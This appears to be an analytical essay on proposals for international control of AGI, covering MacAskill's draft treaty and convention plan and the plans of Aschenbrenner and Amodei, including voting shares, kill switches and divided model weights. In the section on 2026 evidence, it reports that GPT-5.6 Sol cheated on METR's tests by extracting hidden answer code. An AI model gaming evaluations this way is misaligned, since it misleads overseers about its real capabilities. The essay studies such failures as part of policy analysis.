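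Non-members would be "in good standing" if they had neither trained models above the treaty's compute threshold without permission nor attacked a member. Those in good standing would receive API access, a fraction of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Only members could buy frontier chips. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

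MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar defend the narrow founding group in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). They argue that if an intelligence explosion is large enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, and that the worst outcome would be one person controlling it. Moving from one ruler to governments that represent a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by 10^8, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten.

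That comparison depends on measuring growth in multiples. In absolute numbers, the first step adds only a hundred million people, while the second adds more than seven billion. MacAskill calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

### Five years after AGI, or 2045

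The treaty's main trigger concerns control rather than membership. The treaty is interim, and its members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner.

The deadline is five years after AGI is built or 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI is built in 2030, the deadline is 2035. If it is built in 2042, or never, the deadline is 2045. AGI therefore changes the deadline only if it arrives before 2040.

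MacAskill and Hadshar want to postpone the lasting settlement because designing a government for a world with AGI is very hard, and people could do it better with more thought and AGI's help. The delay would disadvantage the other members, who would bargain after the change in power. Intelsat's renegotiation took four years, so five years is a reasonable allowance for diplomacy. Five years could also be long enough for the project to build superintelligence during an intelligence explosion.

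The clause is vaguer than Intelsat's Article IX. MacAskill sets a deadline for the result but none for the steps towards it. He doesn't say who would convene the talks, what majority would adopt the new terms, or whether the interim terms would lapse if the talks failed. If the interim terms stayed in force, the United States would keep its majority through any deadlock, as it did in Intelsat until 1973. The clause also doesn't require the American share to fall, and the United States could ask for a larger one if it had grown stronger by then.

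The deadline also depends on the date of AGI. The draft uses Forethought's definition with the cost test, which requires AI to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. MacAskill notes that some people set a much lower bar for AGI.

Read literally, the definition includes physical work such as nursing and plumbing. AI could take over scientific research and start an intelligence explosion years before robots were cheap and skilled enough for the system to count as AGI, and the five years would not start until then. The cost test is also a problem, because the project would hold much of the evidence on what its own models cost to run.

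An expert committee would decide, "if necessary", when AGI had been reached, and it could presumably choose a date in the past. If it ruled in 2034 that AGI dated from 2030, the members would have one year left to negotiate. If it made the same ruling in 2036, the deadline would already have passed, and MacAskill gives no rule for that case.

### Who would appoint the experts

MacAskill doesn't say who appoints the committee, or who decides that it has become necessary. He does list the major decisions that need a two-thirds majority of votes:

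- which company receives the contract to develop AGI;
- limits on the model's constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave;
- when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights;
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies;
- whether to exclude a willing applicant, and whether a non-member is in good standing;
- amendments to the treaty, and enforcement of the organisation's agreements.

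Appointing the experts is not on the list, and every decision not on it needs only a simple majority. With 52 per cent of the vote, the United States would therefore seem able to choose the experts alone or decide that no committee was necessary. MacAskill does not state this; it is an inference from the list. Other founders would probably object to the gap in negotiating a real treaty.

The gap could benefit the United States by extending the interim terms by up to a decade. If AGI arrived in 2030 and nobody officially set the date of its arrival, the terms could last until 2045 instead of 2035. If AGI arrived in 2037, the extension would be only three years. The incentive to avoid a ruling is therefore greatest if AGI comes early. The United States might still want a prompt ruling if it expected its lead to be greatest just after AGI and preferred to bargain then.

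Adding the appointment to the list of major decisions looks like an easy fix, though how much it would help depends on whether the United States could reach two thirds alone.

### How the votes add up

Each country's votes would follow its equity, divided as follows:

| Holder | Equity (%) | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes |
| Eight other founding members, together | 15 | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10 | Unclear for non-members |
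| Later buyers, in stages | 23 | Countries only |

MacAskill would divide half of the reserved 10 per cent equally among countries in good standing and the other half by population. Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a seat on the board of governors, so a country that relied on the reserved share would probably not have one.

He and Hadshar prefer weighted votes because, under one vote per country, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as many votes per person as the United States. They would fix the weights in advance because AGI might make it possible to create digital citizens, and a country could otherwise gain votes by adding them to its population.

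The United States could win any ordinary vote alone, and no coalition could outvote it on anything, because everyone else together holds 48 per cent. According to Forethought, the aim is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and let the United States run the project day to day.

For a major decision, the United States would need another 14.7 points. Support from all eight other founders would bring it to 67 per cent, just over two thirds. If those founders split their 15 points equally, each would hold 1.875. Without one of them, the group would have only 65.1 per cent, and the United States would need support from later members.

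This calculation counts all the equity in the total. MacAskill gives companies no votes, but he does not say whether their equity still counts when the organisation works out what two thirds is. If only voting equity counts, the American share rises with every point that companies buy:

| Equity held by companies and individuals (points) | Voting equity (points) | American share of votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
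| 0 | 100 | 52.0 |
| 10 | 90 | 57.8 |
| 22 | 78 | 66.7 |
| 23 | 77 | 67.5 |

If companies hold 22 points, the United States has 52 of the 78 votes, exactly two thirds, and could take every major decision alone. If the reserved 10 per cent also turned out to carry no votes, the United States could do so with only 12 points in the hands of companies.

The United States might even start with two thirds of the votes. Until the organisation sold some of the 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the equity would have owners. If unsold equity has no votes, the American share of the vote would be 67.5 per cent on the first day, and it would fall below two thirds only when countries had bought more than one percentage point of the equity. The United States could apparently control when those sales took place.

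Treaty amendments are among the major decisions, so with two thirds of the votes, the United States could rewrite the trigger, for example by changing 2045 to 2065 or deleting the promise of definitive arrangements.

The summary at the start of MacAskill's note includes a rule that would prevent this. Under that rule, a major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). The United States would have to persuade five other founders however much equity companies had bought, and any four founders could block a decision. MacAskill leaves the requirement for founders' agreement out of the draft treaty and gives no reason. Restoring it would help the other founders more than any change to the percentages.

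### Safeguards against an American takeover

Voting rules would be of little use if the United States took the finished system and ignored them. Forethought's 2025 study of Intelsat left open whether members could enforce commitments against one that had gained a decisive advantage over the rest. MacAskill's note proposes physical safeguards for that case.

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half on the territory of other founders, which would limit how much any one government could seize. In 1946, American consultants wanted to spread atomic plants across several countries for a similar reason. The method works less well for AI, because a government that seized half of the chips could still run the whole model if it had the weights.

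If technically feasible, MacAskill would therefore encrypt the weights and give every founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the note, he suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard cryptographic method for dividing a secret such as a decryption key.

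In a version for two people, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person receives one point on the line. The two points together determine the line and reveal the secret, but one point alone reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. To require six founders, the designer would use a curve that six points determine but five do not, and give each of the nine founders one point, so the United States and four allies could learn nothing about the key.

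This protects a stored copy better than a model in use. Chips normally need the weights in readable form to run the model, so a government that seized a working data centre might be able to copy the weights. MacAskill's third safeguard would fit working data centres with kill switches that the leaders of all the founding members could use.

MacAskill does not specify whether one leader could use a kill switch alone. If one could, New Zealand's leader could stop the whole project, which is far more power than the country's share of the votes would give it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes a scheme that could prevent this. Each of several countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. If the eight other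 founders held keys and the minimum was three messages, at least six of them would have to withhold their messages to halt the project.

MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for" kill switches. He credits Lukas Finnveden with a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. An ally could then deny its chips to the United States but could not disable anyone else's.

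These devices would let allies threaten to stop the project if it missed the deadline for definitive arrangements, but none would force the United States to admit a country or open talks. The threat would lose its force once the United States could rebuild the system on chips its partners did not control. Of these devices, only the division of the data centres is in the draft treaty, while the kill switches and the divided weights appear elsewhere in the note.

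### Why Washington might accept

The main attraction for the United States is that it would largely control a monopoly. Other members would give up frontier training outside the project, and the trade rules would press non-members to do the same.

The United States would also share the cost. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade and wants the project to fund runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. If the countries that receive the reserved 10 per cent pay nothing for it, the buyers of the other 90 per cent would have to cover the whole cost. Once that 90 per cent had all been sold, the United States would pay 52/90 of the cost of a $1 trillion run, or about $578 billion. The other eight founders would pay about $167 billion and later buyers about $256 billion.

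Partners could supply people and equipment as well as money. Foreign researchers might hesitate to help build AGI for the United States alone, and some American researchers might be reluctant to work on a purely national government project. A treaty could commit suppliers such as the Dutch firm ASML and the Taiwanese firm TSMC, which are key to chip production, to serve the project first and to expand production. It could also keep advanced chips from countries that were not in good standing.

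MacAskill also lists threats that other countries could make if the United States refused. They could withhold chip-making machines or sell them to China, ban their citizens from working on American projects, or close their markets to American AI. They could start their own joint project, as European countries did with Airbus to compete with Boeing. Some might threaten cyber attacks or strikes on data centres.

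He admits that many of these demands are "far outside the current realm of likelihood", but he argues that governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all power to whoever built it first. He adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would be giving up so little.

The terms are easy for Washington to accept because it would still decide most things, but that also limits what the other countries would gain. A version with the founders' rule and the kill switches would protect allies much better, but MacAskill expects Washington to resist at least the kill switches.

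The likelihood of an international project depends heavily on what American leaders believe about AI. If they expect it to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, the chance to share costs matters more to them. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they would give up more to secure the project, and other countries' threats become more plausible. MacAskill thinks the first situation is more likely, but that an international project is more likely in the second. He doesn't address whether leaders who expected an intelligence explosion would also be the least willing to share control of it.

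### Published criticism and the replies

On the online forum LessWrong, one reader of Forethought's note called the voting scheme a "permanent world dictatorship by Five Eyes", on the grounds that those five countries would have 67 per cent of the votes. In fact, 67 per cent is the combined share of all nine founders. The Five Eyes would hold 59.5 per cent if the eight smaller founders split their share equally, and MacAskill intends the arrangement to be temporary. The reader's broader complaint still holds, because countries outside the founding group could not outvote the United States on any question. The reader also doubted that China would accept so little say, or that Europe would trust the United States enough to join.

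Another reader asked what the failure of the Baruch Plan implied, given that the United States and China already seem to be racing. MacAskill's draft offers China membership, profits and access to chips rather than only demanding that it stop. But China would have to give up independent frontier training at the start, and its minority share of the votes could not change until the definitive arrangements.

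Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, raised the danger of a power grab in an interview with MacAskill recorded in February 2026. He said that people on Twitter had called the plan dystopian because it would put the United States in charge and remove its competitors. MacAskill agreed that there was "a huge tension", but said that the likely alternative was a project run by the United States alone, and that with even five democracies taking part, it was unlikely that all of them would become authoritarian. He added that countries writing an AI's constitution together would each want to stop the AI from helping a leader seize power.

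If each of five democracies independently had a one-in-five chance of becoming authoritarian, all five would do so about once in 3,000 cases. But the United States would have enough votes to make this project's ordinary decisions alone, so its own one-in-five chance is the more relevant figure for them. MacAskill's reply works better for the AI's constitution, because limits on it are a major decision and need two thirds of the vote. Even there, the reply depends on the United States not holding two thirds by itself.

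In another LessWrong comment, a reader defended the project by comparing it with private development. The reader argued that one company might pull ahead of the rest, and that even if several stayed level, their chief executives could be more like a clique than the heads of several governments would be. MacAskill says he has become more hesitant about an international project since first writing the note. He now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to make AI systems do what people intend.

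Bostrom's paper, which predates the draft treaty, criticises the Intelsat model in general. He would rather let investors everywhere buy shares in AGI companies under existing corporate law. He argues that a treaty would take longer to set up and that many governments would struggle to find the money. It might also give foreign partners weaker legal protection. Under American law, a later act of Congress can override a treaty and leave the other parties with no remedy in American courts. The Constitution, however, requires compensation when the government takes private property, including property that foreigners own.

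Bostrom's example comes from the Manhattan Project. In agreements of 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill committed their countries to continue full atomic co-operation after the war unless both agreed to end it. In 1946, after the bomb had been built, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology it had helped to develop. The wartime agreements were not treaties ratified by the Senate, so a formal treaty would be somewhat safer. Bostrom also grants that a project run by governments might seem more legitimate, and that other countries could escape American tax on their share of the profits.

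MacAskill's draft partly answers the objection about money by letting companies and individuals buy equity. Bostrom thinks private investors would also make seizure less likely, since wealthy and influential shareholders would oppose it. Under the draft's voting rules, however, private investors' purchases could raise the American share of votes to two thirds.

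## A convention called when an intelligence explosion begins

The draft treaty would bind the United States and its partners before anyone has built AGI. MacAskill has also proposed a less demanding plan, in which the United States would promise only to pause for a month and hold talks once an intelligence explosion was beginning. Forethought published the plan in January 2026 as *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* and posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum in February.

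### From the panel's decision to the treaties

The plan starts with a threshold that marks the beginning of the explosion. Scores on AI benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), figures on AI investment and macroeconomic indicators would serve as guidelines. A panel of leading experts would make the final decision, so these measures alone could neither start the process nor prevent it.

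The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month once the panel announced that AI had crossed the threshold. It would hold a convention during that month. Another country could send delegates if it verifiably paused its own frontier development and took no aggressive action, such as stealing model weights. MacAskill thinks the key participants would be the United States, some European countries and China.

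The delegates would draft treaties on matters that existing law barely covers. Some treaties would deal with AI itself, including limits on further development, spending on safety, and whether a few parties or many should have superintelligence. Others would deal with what very fast progress might bring, such as new weapons of mass destruction, claims to resources in space, automated armies and police forces, and digital beings that might deserve rights.

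MacAskill acknowledges that this is a very high-level sketch. He doesn't say who would appoint the panel, how many of its members would have to agree, or what records it could demand from AI companies. He also doesn't define "frontier development". Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A pause that stopped only large training runs would let such agents keep improving algorithms. Switching every model off would stop them, but it would also deprive the delegates of the AI advice MacAskill wants them to have.

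### A place at the talks

The panel's announcement would transfer no shares or votes. Delegates from other countries would provide input, but MacAskill expects the United States to make the final decisions, for political feasibility. He compares the convention to the founding of the United Nations, when countries were admitted partly as a reward for opposing the Axis powers but the United States wrote almost all of the charter.

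Joint development of AI is only one possible result of the convention. MacAskill raises it in reply to the objection that the United States would soon be powerful enough to ignore the treaties. He says the United States might keep to them anyway, and that the delegates could agree on guarantees, such as having an international collaboration carry out further AI development. An ally that wanted co-ownership would therefore have to secure it at the convention, because the host would have promised only to hold one. MacAskill has considered giving other countries more power from the start, but he thinks the United States would be much less likely to accept that.

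One month is very little time for this agenda. Intelsat's members needed 27 months to agree on a text and another 21 to bring it into force. The San Francisco conference that completed the UN Charter in 1945 took two months, working from proposals that the great powers had prepared the year before. MacAskill argues that think tanks would have more reason to draft proposals in advance if they knew a convention was coming, and that the delegates could extend the month if necessary.

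Even a successful month would produce only drafts. The United States ratifies a treaty only after two thirds of the Senate consent, and AI development could resume while the senators debated. Unless the pause lasted until ratification, other countries would have given up a month of work for a text that did not yet bind anyone.

### Neither too early nor too late

MacAskill wants the panel to act before AI poses a serious risk of taking over or causing another catastrophe. It also has to act before one country becomes far more powerful than all the others. Until then, other countries can bargain by threatening to steal model weights, withhold essential equipment or, in the extreme case, retaliate with nuclear weapons.

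MacAskill wants the panel to wait until an explosion is clearly a near-term possibility, within the period that governments normally plan for, because politicians would otherwise see it as too remote to bother with. By then, AI should also be better at helping people think through the treaties. He argues that an agreed threshold would turn a gradual change into a single event that politicians and campaigners could respond to.

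There may be no moment that meets both requirements, because the evidence that finally persuades a president might be a breakthrough that has already put the United States beyond challenge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill co-wrote, lists agreements to share power after AGI among the solutions that are achievable only if people work on them before the explosion.

The same work shows how far technology could advance during a delay. If a century of technological progress took ten years, and delegates needed three months to assemble while development continued, they would arrive after two and a half years' worth of progress at the ordinary rate. The pause is meant to prevent this, but it can do so only if it starts on the day of the announcement rather than when the convention opens.

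### Objections to the pause

Some people who expect an intelligence explosion think it could finish within days or weeks, in which case a convention would come too late. MacAskill considers this very unlikely and expects the explosion to take between several months and a few years. He adds that governments could agree in advance that the pause would begin automatically. This would require the US government to have legal authority to stop private companies immediately, and he doesn't say where that authority would come from. He sees no significant downside to holding the convention if progress turns out to be slow.

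A second difficulty arises if the leading country is less than a month ahead. MacAskill expects a longer lead but concedes that the plan might fail without one. If the United States were three weeks ahead and paused for four weeks while China kept working, China would finish a week in front. The American lead would survive if China paused too. Verification is therefore essential when the lead is short, but MacAskill doesn't explain how inspectors would establish within days that another country had stopped. Forethought thinks one possible advantage of an international project is a longer lead, which would leave more room to pause.

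The front-runner might also see no reason to stop, since it could gain more power by continuing. MacAskill gives three replies. A pause would make other countries less likely to steal the weights, cut off supplies or attack first. Political leaders might fear an intelligence explosion, because they are already in charge and can't predict whether they would stay in charge afterwards. And leaders act partly on ideology, so they might accept giving up a small share of an enormous gain in wealth.

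The second reply fits the American government of 2026 badly. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. A leader who does not believe in the danger has no reason to feel uneasy about it. MacAskill thinks advocacy could change leaders' minds, but his plan needs the promise to come before the panel's announcement, when the evidence would be weaker.

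In June, Anthropic called for a verifiable way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development across laboratories in several countries. TNW's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported the company's argument that a pause by a single laboratory would only change who leads. The same reasoning applies to a country, so a US commitment would be easier to obtain if it depended on China making one too. In MacAskill's version, the United States commits first and offers others a seat at the convention to persuade them to follow.

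MacAskill also suggests that AI researchers could apply pressure by forming a "Union of Concerned Computer Scientists", whose members would refuse to do machine-learning research after the threshold unless the United States kept its promise. AI company employees have since made a milder appeal, without threatening to stop work. According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI, about 1,337 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

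MacAskill thinks the most compelling alternative is to regulate immediately, since governments could agree on modest rules while no country has a decisive advantage. He prefers to wait for better-informed talks, and he thinks planning a convention would encourage governments to regulate some of these matters beforehand.

### If the explosion never comes

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that MacAskill does not discuss what would happen without an intelligence explosion. Governments might wait for one while neglecting dangers that build up as AI improves gradually. The panel might also announce an explosion because AI had met some benchmark, even though progress was not exploding.

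A fallback date is a fairly simple remedy for the first problem. MacAskill includes one in his draft treaty but not here. A premature announcement is harder to prevent. Letting experts override the benchmarks helps, but the experts can be wrong too. The direct loss would be a month of development. The greater harm might come later, if governments that had stopped once for nothing refused to stop again. MacAskill does not say whether the panel could call a second convention.

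The reader also thought that many leaders would see the treaty as a waste of time, and that some countries might make larger concessions because they never expected to honour them. That could make the initial promise easier to obtain, but it would also give those countries a strong motive to dispute the panel's verdict.

### What a panel would have seen in 2026

Evidence from 2026 gives some idea of how hard it would be to judge whether an intelligence explosion had begun. The organisation METR tests how well AI systems work on their own. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains METR's main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, and works out the length of task that the model would complete half the time.

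In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same test software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

- Counting them as failures, METR's usual practice, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
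- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is about five and a half years of full-time work.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

If a panel had chosen a 40-hour working week as its guideline, GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed it under the first method and met it under the other two. If the guideline had been one working month, about 170 hours, the model would have met it only under the last method. It isn't obvious which method is right, because finding a hidden answer can take skill but doesn't show that the model could have done the task it was given.

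METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development. This supports MacAskill's choice to let experts decide, because METR's staff could reach a judgement after their main measurement had failed. But they were judging whether a single model could fully automate research, a narrower question than whether an intelligence explosion was beginning.

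#### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, places a model in unfamiliar puzzle games without explaining the rules or the goal. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can carry forward from one step to the next.

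The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long conversations. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness. OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which it described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

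A panel with a 90 per cent guideline would have had to choose a harness before deciding whether Astra had passed. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The Provider Adapter is closer to how a company would use its own model, so it may better indicate what AI can contribute to research there.

Press coverage would have added to the confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent spread widely, including in TNW's own reporting. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which is still a very large increase.

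Neither score is much evidence about an intelligence explosion, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and AI research often has neither. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it is still exploring how a later benchmark might test recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable successors.

#### Evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from within the companies. In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while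 a person supervises.

Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of a task under close human direction. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the company based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages. Outsiders therefore could not easily repeat the calculation.

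Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. A panel that looked only at the rise from 1 to 26 per cent might instead have concluded that an explosion had begun. Anthropic's assessment is also a judgement, because nobody can observe the company working without AI over the same months.

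Heavy use of AI can speed up a project only modestly because the work AI doesn't speed up limits the total gain. In June, The Decoder reported Anthropic's claim that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code, and noted that the real gain in productivity was unclear. Suppose writing code takes half of a project's time, and the other half goes to work such as reviewing code and waiting for experiments. If AI makes only the writing eight times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625 of its former time, so it moves about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has said that human code review became its bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

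MacAskill specifies no numerical thresholds, so those in this table are invented:

| Possible threshold | Measurement in 2026 | Met? | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon of 40 hours | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Depends on how cheating counts | METR, with access from OpenAI |
| 90% on ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) | Depends on the harness | ARC Prize |
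| AI leads a quarter of a company's AI research and development | 26% | Yes | Anthropic |
| AI leads half of it | 26% | No | Anthropic |
| AI doubles the speed of research | Less than double | No | Anthropic |
| Any area of research runs without people | None measured | No | Anthropic |

#### What the panel could have decided

A panel could have agreed fairly easily that AI research was not yet fully automated. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. In October, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) reported that the investor Ben Horowitz thought models still failed to meet four conditions for building improved successors.

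Full automation may be the wrong test, however, because MacAskill describes his threshold in two ways. He defines it as the point at which the explosion begins, but he also wants it to fall when an explosion is clearly "potentially very near". Given the evidence in 2026, a panel would probably have said that the explosion had not begun, since even the company reporting rapid automation saw less than a doubling in speed. But it could reasonably have said that one was potentially near. The two descriptions therefore lead to opposite decisions about calling the convention, and the panel would need instructions on which one to apply.

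The mathematics of growth also makes "beginning" hard to define. If AI capability doubled every four months, every part of the curve would have the same shape, and no month would stand out as the start. A panel might instead look for growth that would become infinite at a fixed date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the generation time (the time AI takes to complete one loop of improving AI) must fall rapidly towards zero.

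For example, if the first generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + … months. That sum never exceeds 24, so any number of generations would fit into two years. If every generation takes twelve months, ten generations take ten years, however large each improvement is. Capability can still grow faster than exponentially. A capability score that was squared each year would go from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. A panel that waited for generation times to fall sharply could miss such an explosion.

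Economic indicators would be of limited use. Investment can rise because investors expect an explosion that never happens, and official output figures appear months after the events they describe. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more specific measures, including the share of AI research spending that goes to capital. If companies replaced researchers with AI, that share should rise as money moved from salaries to computing. It could also rise because chips had become more expensive, so the panel would need to see the companies' accounts.

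Access to such records may matter more than the choice of benchmark. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It adds that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. A company that did not want a pause could stop publishing an index like Anthropic's before it reached the panel's threshold.

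Outside testers also face limits on what they can report. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its own employees'. These evaluators could give a panel much better evidence, provided their contracts allowed them to share it.

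## Plans that widen membership after the United States has a lead

MacAskill wants his convention to meet before any country has pulled far ahead, while the others can still bargain. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each proposed instead that the United States and its closest allies gain a lead first and then make everyone else an offer from a position of strength.

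### Aschenbrenner's inner and outer circles

Aschenbrenner published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its chapter on government, "IV. The Project", is more a forecast than a proposal. He expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence sometime between late 2026 and 2028, probably through a joint venture with the AI laboratories and big cloud-computing firms rather than through nationalisation.

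This government project would begin once scientists, executives and officials agreed that AGI was near. A frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, might persuade them, as might the discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories. The US government would decide when to start.

Allies would join what Aschenbrenner calls "a tighter alliance of democracies for developing superintelligence". He would include the United Kingdom for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for chips, and NATO members and other democracies for their industry. They would pool their resources, as the United Kingdom and the United States did for the atomic bomb under the Quebec Agreement of 1943.

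Aschenbrenner doesn't mention shares or votes, but he says the alliance would provide checks and balances on the use of superintelligence. The Quebec Agreement let Britain and the United States veto each other's use of the atomic bomb, and an alliance on that model would give its members something close to co-ownership. But Aschenbrenner also wants the new data centres, worth trillions of dollars, to be in the United States, so allies would depend on the American government to honour whatever rights they had. MacAskill's draft treaty would reduce that risk by putting half of the computing power in other countries.

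The outer circle would be much larger and include non-democracies. Its members would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the alliance would not use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept restrictions on technology with military uses. Aschenbrenner does not describe a way for countries to move from the outer circle to the inner one.

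### An offer to China once it has lost

Another chapter of Situational Awareness, *The Free World Must Prevail*, contains Leopold Aschenbrenner's only explicit trigger for an offer. The United States would approach China and other adversaries "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". It would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. The adversaries would accept limits on who may build it because they would know they could not win.

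He saw little point in a treaty before then. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, each side would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to do the same. Arms control worked better in the 1980s, he argued, because the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, so neither could have overpowered the other through a crash programme to build more.

Both governments have to judge that the trigger has been met. If Washington thinks it has won and Beijing disagrees, Beijing will refuse the offer. Beijing may also see defeat coming before Washington does and attack before the offer arrives. Aschenbrenner wants the offer to prevent last-ditch sabotage, yet in a footnote he expects a strong incentive to disable a rival's data centres in the limited time before its lead becomes permanent. An American government that waited until victory was clear could easily make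 the offer after that period had passed. He sets no fallback date, so it could also wait indefinitely.

Aschenbrenner hoped for a lead of about two years, which would let the United States spend perhaps six months on safety at a critical point. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not closely follow American ones. Aschenbrenner did not make two years a formal condition, but on this estimate the United States is far from the position in which he would have it make an offer.

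### Amodei's entente

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about what AI could do for health, science and poor countries, but one passage proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, develop powerful AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. Once it had a clear advantage, which might be only temporary, the coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to a wider and wider group of countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Eventually, even its adversaries would be better off accepting the same offer than competing.

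Amodei described the coalition in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would defend one another and would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit other countries that were prepared to meet its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs.

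Amodei proposes a group of states that trade and co-operate while private companies still build the AI. The members would own nothing jointly, so a new member would gain supplies and protection but no vote over what Anthropic or OpenAI trained next.

| Step | Condition | Who decides | What other countries receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: inner alliance | None stated | Not stated | A part in development, perhaps a say over use |
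| Aschenbrenner: outer circle | Recipients give up their own projects | United States and allies | Benefits and a promise of non-aggression |
| Aschenbrenner: deal with adversaries | American victory is clear | United States | Benefits and non-interference |
| Amodei, 2024: wider offer | Democracies have a clear advantage; recipients support their strategy | The coalition, by no stated rule | Benefits |
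| Amodei, June 2026: membership | The applicant meets the coalition's standards | The coalition, by no stated rule | Chips, benefits and mutual defence |

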